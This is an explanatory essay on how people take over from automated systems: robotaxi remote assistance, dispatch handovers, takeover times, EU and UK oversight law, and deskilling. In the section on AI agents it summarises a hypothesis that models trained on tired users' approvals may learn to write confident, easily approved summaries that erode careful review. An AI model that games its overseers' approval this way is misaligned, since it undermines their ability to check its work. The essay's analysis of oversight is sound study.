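Riders in Tesla's driverless taxis can ask for help and speak to an operator. Not every request should lead to a takeover, since a rider who has left her phone in the car only needs someone to unlock the door. A cyclist whose way is blocked by the car also has reason to contact a human, but she cannot use a button inside the car.

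### The handover, step by step

Suppose that the river has flooded and the dispatch software is still sending ambulances down closed roads. A sound handover has five steps:

1. **Warning.** The software detects that crews are arriving much later than it predicted. It sounds an alert and shows the reason, along with how long it can safely continue. "Road data unreliable, take over within two minutes" tells the dispatcher far more than a flashing light.
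2. **Transfer of context.** The screen shows the waiting calls, the position of each ambulance, the assignments already made, and what the software was about to do. It also marks what the software doesn't know, such as which bridges are open.
3. **Recovery of situation awareness.** The dispatcher works out which calls are urgent and which crews can still reach them. Meanwhile the software keeps handling calls in the dry part of the district.
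4. **Confirmation of control.** She presses "I have control". The software stops assigning ambulances and displays her name as the person in charge.
5. **Return.** When the roads reopen, she enters the promises she has made to callers and checks that the software shows the right position for each crew. She then offers control back, and the software confirms that it has accepted.

Context matters most when the helper has not seen the case before. A Waymo assistant answers a request and then returns to a general pool, so a car's next request may go to someone who knows nothing about the last one. Motional's cars send the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which she can approve or replace. The plan gives her something concrete to check, but it may also make her more likely to approve it.

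Without confirmation, the dispatcher and the software may both think they are in charge and send two ambulances to one caller, or each may think the other is in charge and send none. Pilots use read-back to prevent this when control changes hands. Tesla also sets technical conditions before an operator can drive. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped, and the software must grant access and check the connection and the car's condition.

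Handing control back carelessly can undo the benefit of the takeover. If the dispatcher promised a caller an ambulance by telephone but never entered the assignment in the software, it will treat that crew as free. She should also hand control back deliberately, because a system that resumes when she stops typing may do so while she is on the telephone to a hospital.

### Why the person who takes over starts behind

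The third step takes the most effort. In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, divided situation awareness into three levels, according to slides from her company, SA Technologies. A dispatcher who sees an ambulance on the map has reached the first level, perception. She reaches the second, comprehension, when she realises that it is on the wrong side of the river. She reaches the third, projection, when she works out that its crew will run short of oxygen before the bridge reopens.

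Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automating decisions affects this awareness. People made navigation decisions using an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, until the program failed. Those who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide without it. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people had been following the program's conclusions instead of reaching their own.

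A full display is therefore not enough. The dispatcher may have had every ambulance on her screen all morning and still not know which one is free, because she had no reason to work it out. People may also lose the skill itself, more slowly, through lack of practice.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with 30 participants. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions for them. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. An organisation that judges a system by its performance in normal operation will therefore tend to choose the arrangement that makes takeovers harder.

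### The time budget

A takeover works only if everything it requires fits into the time before harm:

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

Researchers on automated driving call the time available for a takeover the "time budget". It is often shorter than it looks because the system must reserve enough time for its fallback. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead. It will reach the closure in 10 seconds. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop, so it must begin braking after 5 seconds. The driver therefore has 5 seconds to take over, and if she hasn't by then, the car should start braking on its own.

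Whether 5 seconds is enough depends on the driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators. The times ran from the warning, or from the event itself, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. In that time a driver has to notice the warning, work out what is happening on the road, choose a response, and get her hands and feet back to the controls.

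*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take control across 520 results. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers had to do different things. In one experiment with a mean of 0.87 seconds, they only had to brake at a red stop sign. In the one with the longest times, they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

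Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. They took over later when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a later analysis of 51 studies, links takeover alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, and head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, to times about 15% shorter. It also links heavier traffic to shorter times, but in one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Heavier traffic may make people more alert but also give them more to understand, so a designer can't assume that it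 will shorten takeover times or that it will lengthen them.

People also use more time when they have it. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe gives these averages for the four most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to complete the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
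| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers tend to steer and brake abruptly when given little time to take over, so the quick responses in the top row don't show that 3 seconds is enough. According to one review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

Average response times also hide the drivers most at risk. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from the slow end of the range, which an analysis of averages can't show. In the dense-traffic experiment, drivers took a mean of 3.52 seconds to touch the controls, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long slow tail, about 11% of drivers would not have touched the controls within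 5 seconds, and about 1% would not have within 7. A 5-second budget would therefore leave about one driver in nine with no time to act, even though it is almost 1.5 seconds longer than the average response.

Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the system predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current situation and add a buffer. If the buffer is too large, the warning comes long before the driver can see any problem, and she may take it for a false alarm. They give no formula for the buffer, and their proposal still needs testing.

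The simulator figures may not carry over to real roads. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, drivers took only 1.14 seconds on average. Manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, which probably explains much of the difference. An ordinary owner watching a film has less reason to expect a warning. Martens and Zhang note that even people in a simulator know they are in an experiment and that something is likely to happen. A quick takeover is also not necessarily a good one, and the 2019 analysis measured only speed, not the quality of the driving that followed.

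None of these numbers shows how long a nurse or a dispatcher needs to take over. A driver is at the scene with the controls in front of her and often needs only to brake or change lane, whereas a dispatcher has to read a dozen calls first. An organisation can measure its own takeover times by staging unannounced handovers, and should plan for the slower times it records.

### Seven companies answer a senator

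A remote assistant takes longer to respond than a driver, because the request must reach her and her answer must travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on 31 March with letters from the seven companies, compares how they manage this delay.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Power of remote staff to move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
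| Aurora | Not disclosed | None |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | None |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | None |
| Nuro | 200 | None |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Can drive at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | None |

"None" means staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate. They can still suggest a path or approve a plan, and the vehicle then moves. Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, and the company says nobody has used it outside training. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team may use the tool.

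Markey's office treats the delays as a safety risk, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote advice dangerous. Waymo replies that delays are tolerable for advice because the car keeps driving and checks each suggestion against its current surroundings. Zoox says much the same, and May Mobility's system rejects expired commands.

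The companies' argument is stronger here. At 30 mph a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, only 1.3 metres more than in 150. But the human assistant also has to look and decide, and Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". In 10 seconds the car would travel 134 metres. For a moving car, the human's thinking time therefore matters much more than the distance to Manila.

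The same figures show why nobody should expect a remote assistant to prevent a crash. A person who takes seconds to answer is too slow, whatever country they work in. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) quotes Markey as saying at a Senate hearing in February that Waymo's overseas staff "may need to intervene in a split second", but Waymo's letter states that the car alone handles collision avoidance.

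Markey has better support for doubting that cars reject bad advice. All seven companies told him that their vehicles would do so, but the car in the Austin school bus case did not. His office asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence contributed. The assistant in that case was in Michigan. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with overseas assistants, who make up about half its total, and it requires them to hold a local licence.

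None of the companies would disclose how often its staff help. Their reasons differ:

- Waymo calls the figures trade secrets and says that the raw number is not material, because the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers.
- May Mobility says that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead.
- Motional gives a proportion instead. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%.

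The first two reasons have some merit. A cautious car may send more requests than a reckless one, and a public ranking by number of requests would favor companies whose cars send fewer. But Motional's percentages can't replace a count, since 90 interactions out of 100 could become 60 out of 1,000. Waymo also says requests per mile have fallen materially. If they fell by half while the fleet drove three times as far, its assistants would have 50% more requests to handle.

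Regulators could ask how many requests went unanswered by the time the car needed an answer, and what the car did then. This would be more useful than asking for the number of requests. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

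Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took an assistant one minute, an invented figure, 70 assistants could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. If each car sent one request an hour, the assistants would be busy 71% of the time.

Now suppose a single event makes every car send three requests in an hour. That produces 9,000 requests, or 150 a minute. The assistants can answer 70 a minute, so the queue grows by 80 a minute.

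| Time since the event began | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,200 | 17 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2,400 | 34 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 4,800 | 69 minutes |

Even if every assistant were fast and accurate, a car would still wait over an hour. In practice the queue would be shorter, because a car stuck at one junction doesn't reach the next and ask again, and not all 3,000 cars would be on the road at once. But the 70 assistants include people who deal with collisions, and Waymo matches each request to an assistant with the right certification, so not all of them can answer every request.

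The result depends heavily on the invented figure of one minute per request. At 20 seconds per request, the same people could answer 12,600 an hour, and there would be no lasting queue. The result also depends on how many requests the cars resolve without help. If the cars resolved 80% of the 9,000 before anyone started on them, 1,800 would remain, well within capacity.

To answer all 9,000 requests at a minute each, Waymo would need 150 assistants on duty, more than twice as many. On a normal day, most of them would have little to do. An operator can instead reduce demand. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, takes cars out of service. It may also bring in more people or move requests to another centre. Cars could also share answers. If one assistant confirms that the signals at a junction are dark, the next twenty cars there don't each need to send a request, provided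 the answer expires before the power returns.

### The San Francisco outage

Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also says the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and that the backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The company paused the service, told cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

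The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage the situation, but not how often things went wrong, because Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. Its account is consistent with either 70 stranded cars or 700. The staffing figures are from two months later, so they can't be used to reconstruct the day either.

Fortune (2025) describes robotaxis stopped in intersections while other drivers swerved around them. It quotes Philip Koopman, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves and called the incident an "operational management failure". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. An assistant who sees one car at a time would struggle to do that.

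SlashGear attributes the trouble to Waymo's dependence on a good internet connection. Waymo says the requests arrived, but there were too many of them. If Waymo is right, a better network would not shorten the queue for human attention.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that it is now giving cars information about power failures so that they can cross more decisively. If a car could safely treat the dark signal as a four-way stop, it had no need to block a junction while it waited for permission, but if it could not, removing the check makes the crossing more dangerous. Waymo evidently believes the cars could cross safely without a check, but it has published no comparison of crossings with and without one. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how operators use remote help, according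 to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### When to stop and when to keep going

If a takeover won't fit into the time budget, the system should start its fallback without waiting for the worker. She can then take her time, because the case is no longer getting worse. When no specialist responds, Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also say their vehicles can bring themselves to a safe stop without a connection. Markey's office objects that a vehicle may be unable to reach a safe place without guidance.

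The right fallback depends on what happens while everyone waits.

| Place | Fallback | Why it is usually safe | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit counter | Hold the application | The visitor can wait or come back | His present permit expires today |
| Clinic | Hold the prescription | A doctor can look at it first | The patient needs the drug within minutes |
| Dispatch desk | Send the nearest free ambulance | A wasted journey does less harm than a missed emergency | It is the last ambulance in the district |
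| Road | Pull over and stop | The car is out of the traffic | There is no shoulder, or the car blocks a fire engine |

Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's 10 mph limit both exist because a car can stop in the wrong place. Low speed gives an operator time to look around and correct a mistake. At 2 mph, a car moves less than a metre a second. An operator taking control at 67 mph over a video link would have little awareness of the scene, a delayed picture and a few seconds to act.

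A designer can avoid some bad stops by listing fallbacks in order of preference. A car that has lost its connection might continue to the next place where it can pull over, stop on the shoulder if it can't get that far, and stop in its lane only if moving would be more dangerous. Dispatch software could keep sending ambulances, choosing them by distance alone, when it detects that its travel-time estimates are unreliable. Crews would take some minutes longer, but callers would still get help while the dispatcher prepared to take over.

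The number of systems that fall back at once also matters. Dozens of driverless cars waiting at dark junctions can close streets that ambulances need, whereas a single car is only a nuisance. A hospital would have a similar problem if its software held every prescription after a network fault and sent them all to one pharmacist. A fallback that passes its tests on a single case may therefore fail when a shared cause triggers it everywhere, so an operator has to rehearse that situation with the number of people who would be on duty.

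## The worker's authority, training and responsibility

A safe fallback gives a worker time to think, but she may also need the freedom to act on her judgment. A permit clerk can see that the system is wrong and still issue the permit because her office's rules or her manager's targets leave her no sensible alternative.

### Five conditions for a real role

The clerk needs five things to have a real part in the decision. In each row of the table, she lacks exactly one of them.

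| What she needs | What happens at the counter without it |
|---|---|
| Power to depart from the output | She sees that the photograph shows someone else, but the software lets her press only "Accept" |
| Time | Her target is one minute per visitor, and checking a second document takes three |
| Relevant information | The screen says "Match" and shows her neither image |
| Competence | She has both passports in her hand and has never learned what a forged stamp looks like |
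| Protection from penalty for a reasonable challenge | She may hold a permit for a second check, but each hold lowers her performance score |

In each case she is likely to approve the permit anyway, which makes her part in the decision nominal.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, gives a more detailed version of this list. It separates having information from noticing it and from interpreting it correctly. An expiry date may be missing from the clerk's screen, shown in small grey type, or clearly visible in a format that she misreads. The office would need to fix the data in the first case, the screen in the second and her training in the third. The framework's conditions for intervening include authority, skill, willingness and the feasibility of the intervention itself. A clerk with full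 authority to stop the system has little real choice if stopping it closes the office.

Protection from penalty is the easiest condition to overlook, because a manager can remove it without changing any rule. Suppose a clerk holds 20 permits for a second check and 3 of the visitors turn out to be impostors. If the office weighs a wrong acceptance at 100, as before, and a delay at 5, the 20 delays total 100 and the 3 wrong acceptances she prevented total 300. Her holds did more good than harm, but a manager who counts the other 17 as mistakes will conclude that she is wrong 85% of the time. The manager should judge each hold by what the clerk knew when she made it, which doesn't protect a clerk who holds permits on a whim.

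### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
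- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together the two articles cover power, information and competence. Neither explicitly covers time, although an office that gives a clerk one minute for a three-minute check could hardly claim to support that clerk. Neither article protects a worker who overrides the system in good faith. The Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but an ordinary override isn't such a report.

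Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because a clerk can understand the bias well and still follow the system's output. Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal requirements are hard to turn into criteria an inspector could test.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services and helping authorities examine applications for residence permits. Software that only confirmed a visitor's identity might fall outside the list, but the system at the counter can also accept or refuse him, so it is probably covered. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. This rule doesn't apply at the counter, where the system compares one visitor with one document.

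These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as dispatch and residence permits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

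### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for systems that identify people by their faces, because the GDPR treats such biometric data as especially sensitive.

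An office can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "Accept" on everything. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than token, and the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By similar reasoning, a match score that determines the outcome in nearly every case might count as the decision, even though a clerk presses the button.

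The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old rule, but keeps restrictions on those that use sensitive data. People affected by a significant automated decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

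A clerk who approves a refusal in two seconds without looking at the images probably fails the British test. The visitor would then keep those safeguards, but they help him only after the refusal.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though most of the evidence he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably. The policies then create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that would be unacceptable without human oversight, point to the employee who makes the final decision, and avoid the question of whether it should use the system.

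Suppose, for example, that the permit office's system alone would give permits to 10 impostors in every 10,000 visitors, and the office will accept no more than 3. It adds a clerk to approve each match. If she catches 20% of the errors, 8 impostors still get permits. She would need to catch at least 70%, and the office has no grounds for relying on her until it has measured how many she catches.

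Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's argument and could reject it.

But people do sometimes catch errors, as did the call screeners in Allegheny County, who could check family records themselves. This limits Green's claim about what people can do, but it supports his demand for evidence, because an agency can't tell in advance whether its staff will be more like those screeners or like the people who followed wrong advice about meals.

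Gaube and colleagues propose asking less of the frontline worker by dividing oversight into three layers. Workers correct individual outputs in real time, specialists look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. An analyst with a year of results could notice that the system is worse at matching older visitors, which a clerk might never see. They also provide a template for recording who watches what and who may intervene. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

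They tried the template in four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, to see whether it was practical, but did not test whether it reduces errors or harm. They also accept much of Green's criticism and warn that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. An agency can use their framework to decide what to arrange, but it still has to supply the evidence that Green asks for.

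### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it.

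One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the light meant the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. Early accounts stressed their error, though the information in the control room was misleading.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone, and also criticised the company for poor oversight of its drivers. She was partly to blame, which makes this a harder case. The objection to the outcome is that the company had put her alone in a car for hours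 with almost nothing to do, yet only she faced criminal charges.

Workers can carry this burden even when there has been no accident. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people who used AI at work in healthcare, finance and management. They describe an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker remains answerable for a decision that the AI has in effect made. The doctors they interviewed still made the final decision, but the bank staff had to explain loan refusals that underwriting software had produced. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, but a clerk at a counter would be in a similar position to the bank staff if she had to explain to a visitor why he was refused a permit because of a score she can't see.

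One way to avoid the crumple zone is to hold each person responsible for what they controlled. If a clerk has ten seconds and no second document, the manager who set those limits should answer for the errors that result. In the Austin case, an inquiry that examined only the assistant's "No" would leave out whoever worded the question and whoever let one answer set the car moving. A clerk who had the time, the images and the authority but didn't look is still responsible for not looking.

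### Automation and the loss of skill

A worker with full authority can still lose the skill to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator is expected to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. But she gets less practice than an operator who does the job by hand, and skills fade without use.

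Bainbridge also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it manually and could draw on that experience, which their successors lacked. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

A counter clerk who once compared 200 faces a day might now see only the 20 that the system flags as doubtful. She would no longer see the easy cases, which taught her how much an ordinary face changes in nine years, and a clerk who joins after the system arrives would never see them.

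Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them, so people start to approve requests by habit. They then lose practice and awareness of the task, and become worse at noticing mistakes. The paper summarizes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train a model on approvals from tired users, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even rarer.

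This is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. Developers report that supervising coding agents is tedious and leaves them remote from their own code. Other evidence it cites concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, which is different from overseeing an agent for months. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

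### Skill loss in colonoscopy

A study of Polish doctors comes closer to measuring the loss of a professional skill. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

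| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If skill loss caused the whole fall, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed something they would have found before. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

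But the researchers did not randomly assign which doctors were exposed to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The bottom row shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the workload could explain that, and so could doctors searching less actively in every examination. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts or whether practice without AI reverses it. The findings give hospitals good reason to monitor how their doctors perform without AI, but they are weak evidence about how much skill doctors lose.

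### What dispatch and ambulance staff do and say

Interviews and observation in emergency services show what the five conditions mean under pressure. For *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed a dispatch desk in Wales before anyone had built an AI system for it. A clinician and an allocator monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams to about 15. They first decide which calls on the list to open, then which to investigate by listening in or contacting the scene, and finally whether to send a team. The list may hold 250 calls, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen.

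The pair interacted with each other or with outsiders about once every two minutes. Often one told the other something unprompted, such as which team would soon be free. They gave about ten such general updates an hour and asked for about three. When they worked from different places, they often muted their outside calls, so neither could follow the other's conversations and each had to report them afterwards. Software that read only the typed record would miss much of what they know.

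It would also compete for their attention. If a system flagged 5% of calls, an invented figure, it would add about four alerts an hour to roughly 31 interactions, and at least 85 of the day's 100 alerts would not lead to a dispatch. The desk had a similar experience without AI when call-takers could flag calls for the specialists. Call-takers found suitable cases hard to recognise, raised many false alarms and missed many real cases. The service removed the feature. Wilson and colleagues still think software could help with the first decision, which calls to open. Staff would still make the later two decisions.

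Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 ambulance crew members in the United States. Nineteen worried about AI's accuracy, eleven about losing their professional autonomy, and nine about over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among newer staff. Nine raised liability. One said that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it."

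They were open to some uses of AI. They suggested that it could transcribe speech, keep track of a protocol, or check a drug dose before they gave it, which would mean asking the system to catch their errors. But the researchers had asked them to imagine an AI that was always accurate, so these suggestions may overstate how much they would want a real one. The interviews recorded opinions about mostly hypothetical systems, and nobody observed the crews at work. Whether AI would erode their skills is still unknown.

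### Practising with a simulated caller

AI can also give workers practice. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system that simulates emergency callers for trainees in Nashville and assesses how well the trainees followed the rules. Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. On 1,244 real calls, the system's assessments matched experts' assessments about 95% of the time.

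Trainees could dispute their results, and quality assurance staff checked the recordings. They found that 28% of the reported system errors were the trainee's own mistakes. One trainee had asked for an address without verifying it, believing that asking was enough. The review did not attribute the rest to trainees, so the office would have been wrong to dismiss complaints as excuses. After the developers changed the feedback to mention what trainees had done well, the share who finished difficult sessions rose from 76% to 89%, though there was no comparison group.

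The study did not measure whether trainees handled real calls better or cover coordination with dispatchers. The trainees talked to an AI to learn how to question callers, not how to judge a system's advice. A call-taker could do well in every session and still accept a wrong recommendation when she starts using decision-support software.

### What training should rehearse

Several of the ambulance workers told Hou and colleagues that people under stress fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion. If so, staff have to practise the unusual parts of working with a system before they need them. Bainbridge warns that an operator who has learned only to follow instructions will struggle with a fault that the instructions don't cover. Training should therefore make basic steps automatic but vary the cases enough that workers also have to think. The failures in the earlier sections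 suggest that workers should rehearse unclear cases, wrong outputs and handovers.

Training for unclear cases may benefit more from varying the people involved than from adding types of incident. Chen and Ma first assumed that trainees needed more types of incident, then learned from the trainers that a greater variety of callers mattered more. Handling a heart attack call is a different exercise when the caller is calm than when the caller is panicking and speaks little English. At the counter, trainers could present the same nine-year-old photograph with a talkative visitor, a frightened one, and one whose companion answers for him. In some of these exercises, the right answer should be "Cannot tell", so that clerks learn to use it.

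Practice sessions that include wrong recommendations must also include correct ones. If every recommendation in a session is wrong, a clerk can get full marks by rejecting them all, and she may take that habit back to a desk where most recommendations are sound. The trainer should score how often she follows good advice and rejects bad advice. She also needs to handle some cases without the AI, including easy ones, to keep up the skill that the system would otherwise replace. The Welsh clinicians get this practice because their rota has them treating patients in the field for most of their shifts.

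Workers see too few errors in ordinary work to learn from them. If the system wrongly accepts one visitor in 1,000 and a clerk serves 200 a day, she sees about one such case a week, and probably nobody tells her if she misses it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. For example, an office could send a colleague to the counter with someone else's passport and cancel any permit the clerk issues.

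A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how well one person catches mistakes. If a clerk catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Pooled results from ten clerks would show much more clearly whether the office can rely on them. Green wants this evidence before an agency uses a system.

The whole team should rehearse handovers in the places where its members normally work. At the Welsh desk, a drill with both people in one room would not reveal what they stop overhearing when one works from home. Drills should start without warning and leave out some context, so that the worker has to find out what she hasn't been told as she rebuilds her picture of the situation. Each drill should continue to the point where she hands control back, and some should end with the system refusing to accept it.

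All these exercises produce records of individual mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. A clerk who expects to be judged on planted impostors may start holding every doubtful visitor, and her results would then reflect her fear of the test. The office can reduce that risk by using individual results only to decide who needs more practice and reporting everything else for the office as a whole.
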